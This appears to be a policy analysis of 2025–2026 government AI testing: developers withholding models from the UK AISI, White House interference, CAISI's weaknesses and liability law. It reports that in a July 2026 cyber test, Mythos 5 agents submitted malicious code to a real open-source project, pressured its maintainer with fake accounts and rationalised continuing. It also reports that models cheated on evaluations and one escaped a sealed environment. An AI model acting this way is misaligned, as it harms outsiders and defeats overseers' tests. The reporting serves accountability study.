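Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time any developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* claims only that this was a first for an Anthropic model. That claim is safer because in 2025 AISI apparently received a major Google model only after its launch.

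Only some organizations in the United States received Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that they included bodies comparable to AISI. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that September after months of talks, but didn't have Mythos 5.1 either.

Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.1, with stronger safeguards. AISI could presumably use that version like any other customer and try to break its safeguards, but the safeguards would have interfered with a capability test.

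Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision. The restriction to American organizations doesn't fully explain it, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and AISI was still able to test it, as Ticong points out. A more worrying possibility is that Anthropic was reacting to bad publicity. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in 10 of its 122 cyber test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic was punishing the institute. OpenAI's agents had also misbehaved in AISI's tests, but OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards.

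Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber tests while it tightened its security. That could explain why AISI did not get the model, though comparable American organizations apparently got it despite the pause. Or Anthropic may have been following a White House request that became public about three weeks later.

If Anthropic acted on its own, the case shows how much power a developer has over its tester, and if it was following the White House, how much a foreign government has. Either way, AISI had seen Mythos 5 misbehave but couldn't check the improvement in Mythos 5.1 before it came out. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

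British officials privately worried that American developers were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration, but the government was careful not to criticize Anthropic in public. Governments are often polite about allies' companies, and Britain's also needed access to Anthropic's next model to test it. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before.

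### Does AISI have any power?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary access "has no teeth", and called for compulsory testing. He is right about access, since AISI could do nothing when Anthropic left it out. But a British law requiring testing might not have been enough in this case, because Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Parliament would have had to make access to the underlying model a condition of selling Fable 5.1 there.

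The British government replied that OpenAI had shared Astra. This is good evidence that AISI still mattered to at least one leading developer, and that a tester can write unflattering reports and keep its access. The reply doesn't answer Newton-Rex, because OpenAI was as free to refuse as Anthropic was.

Competition between developers gives AISI some protection, because journalists notice and ask why when one company withholds a model and its main rival doesn't. But AISI could still become more cautious without anyone threatening it. A team that hopes to test a company's next model may soften a sentence about the current one. AISI's published findings on named models, including the universal jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5, suggest that it hasn't become very timid, but outsiders can't compare what it published with what it left out.

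Testers can also come to depend on developers' help. The staff and computing power that Anthropic promised government testers in 2026 should improve the tests, but they also add to the support that the company could withdraw.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Developers can weaken testing by withholding a model or by sharing it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025, and published its first safety report on the model only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking promises it made at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies at the summit had promised to be open about their safety testing, including any part governments played in it.

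Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI had been among the model's testers. Time magazine reported that AISI got the model only after the March launch. Both statements can be true, because Google's reply would be true whether AISI tested the model before or after the launch.

The dispute was partly about what counts as a release. A company that calls a public launch "experimental" can give a tester access weeks later and still claim that the test came before the full release. The parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to give the dates of outside tests. Both changes would take little effort and reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

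AISI eventually got Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google's conduct was less of a snub than Anthropic's, but it was arguably as damaging to the purpose of early testing. A tester that finds a dangerous flaw after launch can still get it fixed, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but by then people may have exploited it.

### The White House request

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report the next day.

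The administration's official reason was that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, as Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. The concern is reasonable for a model that can break into networks, and AISI's own tests that summer had shown that agents can get out of control in a government laboratory. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and its findings help American defenders too.

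A senior administration official gave Politico another reason for going first: "Because they're American companies". That reason has more to do with ownership than security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, had predicted something similar after the Mythos 5.1 decision. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British institute that expects early access may look like a foreign attempt to govern American technology. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

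The same official said the policy had applied to "every new frontier model", but AISI had tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both can be true if American agencies had finished reviewing the two models before AISI tested them. In that case, Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI only because the American review wasn't over, though neither the company nor the White House has confirmed this.

A rule that lets one government test a model first can keep another from testing it before release. Under Executive Order 14409, American agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. If they use all 30 days and AISI then needs another 14, the developer must either delay its release by two weeks or go ahead without AISI's tests, and a company racing its rivals will often go ahead. AISI and its American counterpart avoided this problem with o1 by testing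 it together.

A government can also threaten a tester's access far more seriously than a company can. Suppose AISI tests six models a year from each of five American developers. If one developer cuts it off, AISI loses 6 of those 30 tests, and the refusal stands out because the other four still cooperate. If the White House persuades all five to refuse, AISI loses all 30, and each company can blame the government.

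Access could also become a bargaining chip. Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting on the Mythos 5.1 decision from the American side, suggested that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". He was not speaking for the administration, but if American officials took the same view, AISI's ability to test for biological weapons risks could depend on how Britain regulates social media.

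The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days.

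The reversal was a diplomatic success, but it gave AISI no new right. Reports did not specify whether American agencies would still go first. AISI now relies on its minister to keep its access to American models. That makes it harder for the institute to stay independent of politics, even if the minister never interferes with a test.

The British government was still willing to criticize the companies that gave it access. In a speech planned for October 12, the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was going to argue that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But Britain also planned to use frontier AI to defend its own ministries against cyberattacks, which could make it a customer of the companies AISI tests and give ministers another reason to stay on good terms with them.

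### What AISI has tested since

AISI seems to have regained access to the most capable models. On December 1, it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. This simulated network has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted route in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

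AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. An ordinary customer can't do that, so OpenAI must have cooperated. The published results show that AISI could measure GPT-6.2 Astra's underlying ability, but not that AISI had the model before its release.

There is better evidence that Anthropic gave AISI early access. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card, published two days later, has a section on AISI's testing. AISI could hardly have tested the model and got its results into the card within two days, so it probably had the model before the release.

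After the Mythos 5.1 decision, The Next Web suggested that AISI's exclusion would look like an exception if it got Anthropic's next frontier model early. After Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, Kelly reported that the company had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Mythos 5.2 then apparently reached AISI early, but only after the White House had changed its mind. This is at least as consistent with Anthropic following Washington's wishes as with it deciding to trust AISI again.

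### CAISI's director, budget and reporting line

CAISI's problems are with its own government, not with a foreign one that could cut off its supply of American models. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, ABC News reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was running it as well as his own agency.

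A director whose superiors can dismiss him within days needs unusual courage to report that a favored company's model is dangerous. Governments can protect officials from this pressure. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which covertly tested four chatbots in 2026, serves a 15-year term, and the president can't fire him. Neither CAISI nor AISI, whose staff work under a minister, has such protection.

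CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people, about a third as many as AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computers. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, but its budget still looks small for a center with agreements covering five of the world's leading developers. Khan estimated that compulsory testing would require about ten times as much.

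A small budget also makes a tester less independent. If CAISI can't afford enough computing power or engineers to build its own scaffolds, it has to accept help from the companies it tests or do a quicker, weaker test. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion of AISI from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The White House was holding back the better-equipped institute by asking developers to keep models from AISI until American tests were over, although the NSA and other agencies can also test models.

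CAISI's staff may be unsure who they report to. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage the center with him, according to a Reuters summary of a report by the technology news site The Information. Under the plan reported that October, three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to both Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the change necessary. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

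One political appointee, Cairncross, could influence all three of the government bodies most likely to discover that an American model is dangerous. His office asked developers to withhold models from AISI. The NSA must consult him when it decides whether a model is a covered frontier model, and under the plan he would help direct senior staff at the civilian tester.

Critics fear that officials will politicize CAISI's decisions, or alter or mute its findings to please the industry. There is no public example of an altered finding. But an alteration would be hard to trace under this arrangement, because an informal instruction may leave no record of who gave it. If a report disappeared, the White House could say that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department could say that the White House was directing CAISI's staff.

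Others think the change could help, because being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The withdrawal of Fable 5 supports part of this argument, because Amazon's jailbreak report reached people who could use the government's powers. If CAISI's leaders worked close to those people, a serious finding might get the same attention.

But influence over policy doesn't make CAISI independent. An official who wants American companies to beat China has a reason to act on some findings and ignore others. The money also hadn't arrived by November, so CAISI had apparently taken on the political risk without getting the main practical benefit. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the center to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. The center could keep its influence, and officials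 would find it harder to hide results they disliked.

### Halted reports

Publishing test results supports a tester's independence because outsiders can then check whether it treats everyone alike. The ABC News report compares AI testing with car safety, where a government agency crashes cars into walls, analyzes the results and shares them with the public. A carmaker can complain about a bad rating but can't keep it secret.

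Before CAISI stopped publishing, its recent reports on named models were mostly about Chinese systems. Those reports may have been accurate, and Chinese models that anyone can download are easier to discuss openly than secret American prototypes. But a tester that publishes the weaknesses of foreign products and keeps quiet about domestic ones will look like it is promoting its own country's industry.

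### Who checks the NSA?

In the classified tests under Executive Order 14409, the NSA should be fairly independent of developers because it is a government agency and sells no models. But it both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and applies it, which is the Federation of American Scientists' main objection.

Suppose the benchmark gives too much weight to one kind of attack. A model that excels at another kind would fall below the threshold, and its developer could release it without the 30-day review. The staff who chose the benchmark would be checking their own choice, and everyone else would see only that the model wasn't covered. The benchmark could also wrongly place a harmless model above the threshold and delay its release.

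The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as outside assessors. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, a program in which independent assessors examine cloud computing services before federal agencies authorize their use. The federation also wants NIST to publish qualifications for trusted partners that are based on what an organization does. Currently, a hospital network or a power company can't tell whether it is eligible, and nobody can tell whether officials chose a partner for its importance or its connections.

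This remedy would work better against developers' influence than against political influence. The research centers can't easily take money from AI companies, because their contracts with the government restrict outside work. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be checking one part of the department while depending on another for contracts. They would probably catch technical errors, but they might be slower to accuse a general of relaxing the standard for a politically useful company. An assessor that answered to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, would be more independent, though it would need to hire more specialists.

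Publishing the qualifications for trusted partners seems easy to justify. It would reveal nothing about how to attack a network, and it would let rejected applicants object.

### How much secrecy does security require?

Some secrecy is necessary. A working jailbreak is a set of instructions for misuse, and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. A hostile state can also use test results to decide which models are worth stealing. The government may need time to repair its own systems before others learn that a new model can break into them.

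These reasons justify keeping different things secret for different lengths of time:

- **Test questions** may have to stay secret for as long as the government uses them.
- **Attack methods** should stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, and longer if the same method works on other models.
- **Scores and general findings** need a delay while defenders prepare, but it is hard to justify withholding them for good.
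- **The model's name and the dates of the test** are rarely dangerous once the model is on sale.

AISI's report on Zero Energy shows that a government can publish a very worrying result about named American models while warning readers that the models might do less with their safeguards on. If AISI can do this, the security argument doesn't justify CAISI's complete silence about American models.

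Some findings, such as those from a test involving nuclear weapon designs, are too dangerous to publish even in summary. Members of Congress with access to classified material could still see them. Officials would then have to justify their decisions to someone outside the administration, though the public would have to trust those members to ask the right questions.

### How each failure weakens accountability

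The failures of 2025 and 2026 weakened different parts of accountability as Bovens defines it.

| Failure | What it mainly weakens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests | Explanation | The developer didn't have to show AISI the model or give a reason |
| Google apparently shared Gemini 2.5 Pro late | Consequences | AISI's findings came too late to affect the launch |
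| The White House asked developers to hold models back from AISI | Explanation | A foreign government stood between AISI and the developers |
| CAISI lost two directors, has little money and informally reports to the White House | Judgment | Its staff have fewer resources and more reason to fear bad news |
| CAISI stopped publishing | Consequences | Customers, voters and most legislators can't react to a finding they never see |
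| The NSA sets the classified standard and applies it | Judgment | Nobody outside the government can correct a mistake |

A second tester should make each of these failures less serious, because CAISI may still test a model that AISI can't get, and AISI may publish findings when CAISI won't. That protection failed for Mythos 5.1. AISI didn't have the model before its release, and CAISI was no longer publishing, so customers had no government findings on it when they decided whether to use it.

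## Who answers when a test or a tested model causes harm?

A government test can go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber evaluation began acting against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI had chosen the conditions, but Anthropic had built the model behind most of these actions, so each could blame the other. Harm from a model released after a government test would raise the same problem, probably in court.

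### The July 2026 incident

The agents took their 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, while AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly to let them download tools, so they did not have to break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

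In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, apparently because it misidentified the project as part of the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but AISI's security staff first noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28. They stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

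The test conditions can't explain everything, because the models behaved differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the two were equally prone to such behavior, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That figure assumes that the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

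### What AISI and Anthropic accepted

AISI accepted much of the blame. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. Such monitoring might have stopped the agents days earlier. But AISI pointed out that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

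Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had not limited the agents' network access. With the classifiers off as well, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

AISI had some warning. The AI Security Institute's list of publications shows that on July 21, four days before the trouble began, it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a sealed test environment. Cheating on a test is much less serious than deceiving a stranger, and AISI says it had never seen agents try to manipulate real people. Still, AISI knew that the models it tested would look for forbidden shortcuts, so it had good reason to close the most obvious one.

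Anthropic first said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August it had accepted more responsibility. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers this incident and three others, in which its models got into real systems from another outside tester's environment. The company blamed poor operational security, but also two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can carry on with its task, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

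Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, so it can't easily claim it didn't know about them either. It also admitted that its security work that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic's detailed assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed on October 23. It confirms AISI's count of nine runs and notes that AISI no longer allows open internet access by default. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the model's behavior severe.

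### AISI's study of the model

AISI published its own study of the model the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about who was real. They took the work summary the model had been using just before the attack, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

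After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 30%.

Its reasons were often poor. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

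They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realized they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, since newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. This matters for accountability because Anthropic can reasonably claim to have fixed the fault only if the better behavior is largely due to improved training.

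### The outside review

Neither investigation was fully independent. AISI was studying an incident in its own laboratory, and its study covered only the model's part in that incident. It worked closely with Anthropic, which let a few researchers at both organizations read the full transcripts. AISI had only indirect evidence of the causes because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had that information but was judging its own product.

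In August, AISI said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. By the time AISI published its study, it was sharing transcripts with METR. The review does not seem to have been published. It was not on AISI's list of publications in late November, though METR might publish it elsewhere.

METR is also investigating Anthropic's three other incidents, under an extendable eight-week agreement. Anthropic gave METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The announcement of the agreement excludes the AISI incident, so this investigation doesn't replace an investigation of that incident.

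### Explanation, judgment and consequences

By Bovens's first test, both organizations did well. AISI published an account within a week of discovering the problem, named its own errors, and contacted the people affected and GitHub, which hosted the project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed. Anthropic took longer to explain its model's conduct but did so in detail.

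Judgment was weaker because both AISI and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. AISI could judge the model competently, but it had a reason to emphasize the model's faults over its own, while Anthropic had a reason to emphasize AISI's. Ministers and Parliament can question AISI, but they would need technical help to decide whether its safeguards had been adequate. METR is supposed to provide an independent opinion on that.

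Neither organization has announced a penalty for anyone. AISI has added network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. This sensible principle puts the main duty during a test on the tester.

The developer imposed the most visible consequence on the testers. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and asked every tester using reduced cyber safeguards to follow a list of practices, such as working without internet access by default and stating what is off limits. The practices are reasonable, and AISI had reached similar conclusions. But the company being tested now sets conditions for its testers, which reverses the usual order. A regulator or legislature could set the same rules for developers and testers.

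### If the July incident had caused damage

The Record noted that this run of incidents had raised questions about liability. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers, the victims could have sued in Britain under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, which allows claims against government departments for their employees' negligence. Because AISI ran the agent, they could have accused it of causing the damage, rather than only failing to prevent it. They would have had a better chance of recovering the cost of damaged property than of recovering purely financial losses, which English negligence law rarely compensates.

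Victims in the United States would find it harder to sue AISI in their own courts, because American law gives foreign governments broad immunity. The law makes an exception for some injuries and property damage in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer in Maryland with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad. A lawsuit over harm done by an agent running on AISI's computers in Britain would face the same difficulty.

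Victims could also sue Anthropic. They might argue that it had supplied a model with known faults, and Anthropic might reply that AISI had removed the protections and opened the connection. A court could divide the cost between Anthropic and AISI. An access agreement could settle this in advance, but the public doesn't know whether AISI's agreements do.

### When a model causes harm after a government test

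After a model's release, the developer is the more obvious defendant. A victim would probably rely on two kinds of claim.

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

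A product liability claim concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The victim argues that a dangerous design defect or the lack of an adequate warning caused the injury. Courts are still deciding whether AI software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The companies involved later agreed to settle. The European Union's revised product liability directive expressly covers software, including AI, for products sold from December 9, 2026.

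A government test that found no serious problem would help the developer defend against either claim. It would suggest that the company had looked for dangers and let capable outsiders look too. It might also help persuade a jury not to award punitive damages, which American courts use to punish especially bad conduct.

But it would only be evidence, and not very strong evidence. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous flaw, which would cause $400 million of damage on average, and a government test catches half of such flaws. Before the test, the expected damage is $40 million. A clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and the expected damage to about $21 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $10 million would be worth taking, so a developer that skipped it would still be careless under the barge formula.

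A bad test result could hurt the developer in court more than a good one would help. If testers find a dangerous flaw and the company releases the model anyway, it can't claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. For example, if someone had used a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 to cause serious damage, the victims' lawyers would have asked why Anthropic launched the model while AISI was making progress toward finding one. The risk of lawsuits can therefore make findings from voluntary tests harder to ignore, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer short tests and reports with little detail.

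Courts may struggle to judge a government test. CAISI doesn't publish results for American models, some of its work is classified, and federal agencies can restrict what their employees say in private lawsuits. A developer could tell a jury that the government had tested its model, even if the victim's lawyers couldn't ask the testers how many days they had or what they didn't test. A judge might exclude such evidence as misleading.

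### Why victims can rarely sue the government tester

The American government can be sued only where Congress has agreed to it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows people to sue over federal employees' negligence, with several exceptions. The most important exception protects decisions that involve judgment about policy.

The Supreme Court applied this exception to safety inspections in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 had killed most of the people on board, and the victims' families argued that federal officials had been careless when they certified the aircraft. Officials had only spot-checked the manufacturer's work. The Court ruled that deciding how much to check, with limited staff, was the sort of choice that Congress had protected.

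CAISI makes similar choices when it decides which models to test, for how long and for which dangers. A victim who sued, arguing that CAISI should have tested a model for another week, would probably lose.

Another exception covers misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), a couple overpaid for a house after relying on a careless federal appraisal that missed serious defects. The Court rejected their claim. A business that bought an AI model because of a mistaken government report would probably face the same obstacle.

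The government loses this protection when its employees break a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving required test data. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. As far as is publicly known, CAISI's voluntary agreements contain no mandatory steps of this kind. A law requiring CAISI to run particular tests would therefore make it easier to sue the government if CAISI skipped them.

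AISI has different legal protection with much the same effect. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that public authorities, like private people, generally have no duty to protect someone from harm by a third party. The main exception is when an authority has assumed responsibility for that person's safety, and AISI's disclaimers make it hard to argue that it has done so. If a criminal misused a model that AISI had tested, the victims would probably have no claim against AISI for missing the danger. They might have one if AISI's own agent had attacked them.

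So a victim usually has to recover damages from the developer or from the person who misused the model, who may have no money. This makes it especially important that a government test doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits too.

### What federal approval does to a lawsuit

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. Since most American injury claims rest on state law, a federal approval can block them. Two Supreme Court cases, decided a year apart, show that the outcome depends heavily on the statute behind the approval.

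A balloon catheter burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, alleging that the catheter's design and label were defective. The FDA had approved the device before it went on sale, and the federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that an injury claim under state law can impose such a requirement, because a company that loses has to change its product. The Riegels therefore couldn't pursue claims that demanded more than the FDA did.

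The Court relied partly on how thorough the review was. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for this kind of approval, and the company then needed permission for any change affecting safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused to block claims over a pacemaker that had gone through a review averaging about 20 hours, in which the FDA mainly checked whether the device was similar to one already on sale.

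*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that it couldn't be liable for using an approved label. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times, and that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The law on prescription drugs also had no clause like the one for devices.

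| Federal check | Required by law? | What officials decide | Effect on injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval of a medical device (*Riegel*) | Yes | Whether the device is safe and effective enough to sell | Blocks claims that demand more than federal rules do |
| Lighter device review (*Lohr*) | Yes | Mainly whether it is similar to a device already on sale | Generally doesn't block them |
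| Approval of a drug and its label (*Wyeth*) | Yes | Whether the drug may be sold with that label | Doesn't block them if the company could have added a stronger warning |
| Voluntary test by CAISI | No | Nothing about whether the model may be sold | Doesn't block them; may be evidence of care |

A voluntary AI test has less legal force than any of these reviews. No statute requires it or bars states from requiring more, and CAISI doesn't decide whether a company may sell a model. The developer can add safeguards or delay the release at any time, so it is in a much worse position than Medtronic was to argue that federal law prevented it from being more careful. Executive Order 14409 doesn't help the developer either, because the section on frontier models creates no requirement that a state lawsuit could conflict with.

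State law may protect a company that meets federal standards, but voluntary tests often won't qualify. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable for a product that met mandatory federal safety standards for the risk in question. Without such a standard for AI, a developer can't get this presumption by passing a voluntary test.

### Proposals to exchange testing for legal relief

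Congress could make a federal AI test much more valuable to developers by tying legal protection to it. OpenAI proposed something similar in March 2025, in its submission to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan. Companies would voluntarily partner with the federal government, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and help it evaluate models. In return, they could receive liability protections, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI complained that states had already introduced 781 AI bills that year.

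Supporters can reasonably argue that legal relief would give developers a reason to join voluntary testing, since they otherwise gain little from a test that might embarrass them. One federal process would also be simpler than dozens of state ones. But while relief from state rules replaces one set of government requirements with another, relief from injury claims leaves victims without compensation. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company might have earned both kinds of relief by cooperating, even if the tests went badly.

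That August, OpenAI suggested a narrower exchange to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It wanted the state to treat developers as complying with California's rules on frontier AI if they had signed either the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. California didn't accept this. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, lets the state recognize equivalent federal rules on reporting safety incidents, but a testing agreement with CAISI doesn't excuse a developer from the rest of the law.

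The federal government hasn't adopted the exchange either. The July 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI a role in evaluating models but did not offer liability protection in return. Some politicians have tried to give companies relief from state laws without asking for tests. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which may help developers whether or not they cooperate with CAISI.

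OpenAI's position has changed since then. Its 2026 blueprint opposes blanket safe harbors, and the company supports the FRONTIER Act, which would override state AI laws but give developers no immunity from lawsuits. So what remains of the proposal is mainly to replace state regulation with federal rules. As of early December 2026, no federal law gives a developer immunity because a government institute tested its model.

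*Riegel* shows that a ban on state "requirements" can block injury claims even if it never mentions lawsuits. A legislator who wants one national set of testing rules, but also wants victims to be able to sue, should therefore include a clause that expressly preserves their claims.

### Whether developers have used this defense

Developers don't appear to have cited government testing as a defense in the best-known lawsuits over chatbot harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed misuse of the product and cited its terms of use and the many times ChatGPT had urged him to seek help.

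A government test would have been little use to OpenAI in that case. OpenAI released the model, GPT-4o, in May 2024, three months before it signed its first agreement with the American institute. The two institutes have also concentrated on hacking and biological weapons, so a good result would be little evidence of how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager. The parents alleged that OpenAI had squeezed its own safety tests into a week to launch ahead of Google.

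So far, developers have made the argument more in public than in court. Anthropic, for example, made it publicly when the government forced Fable 5 offline. It is more likely to reach a jury after a cyberattack or a biological attack, because government testers look for those dangers. Even then, the jury would need to know which version the testers examined, what they found and what the developer did about it.
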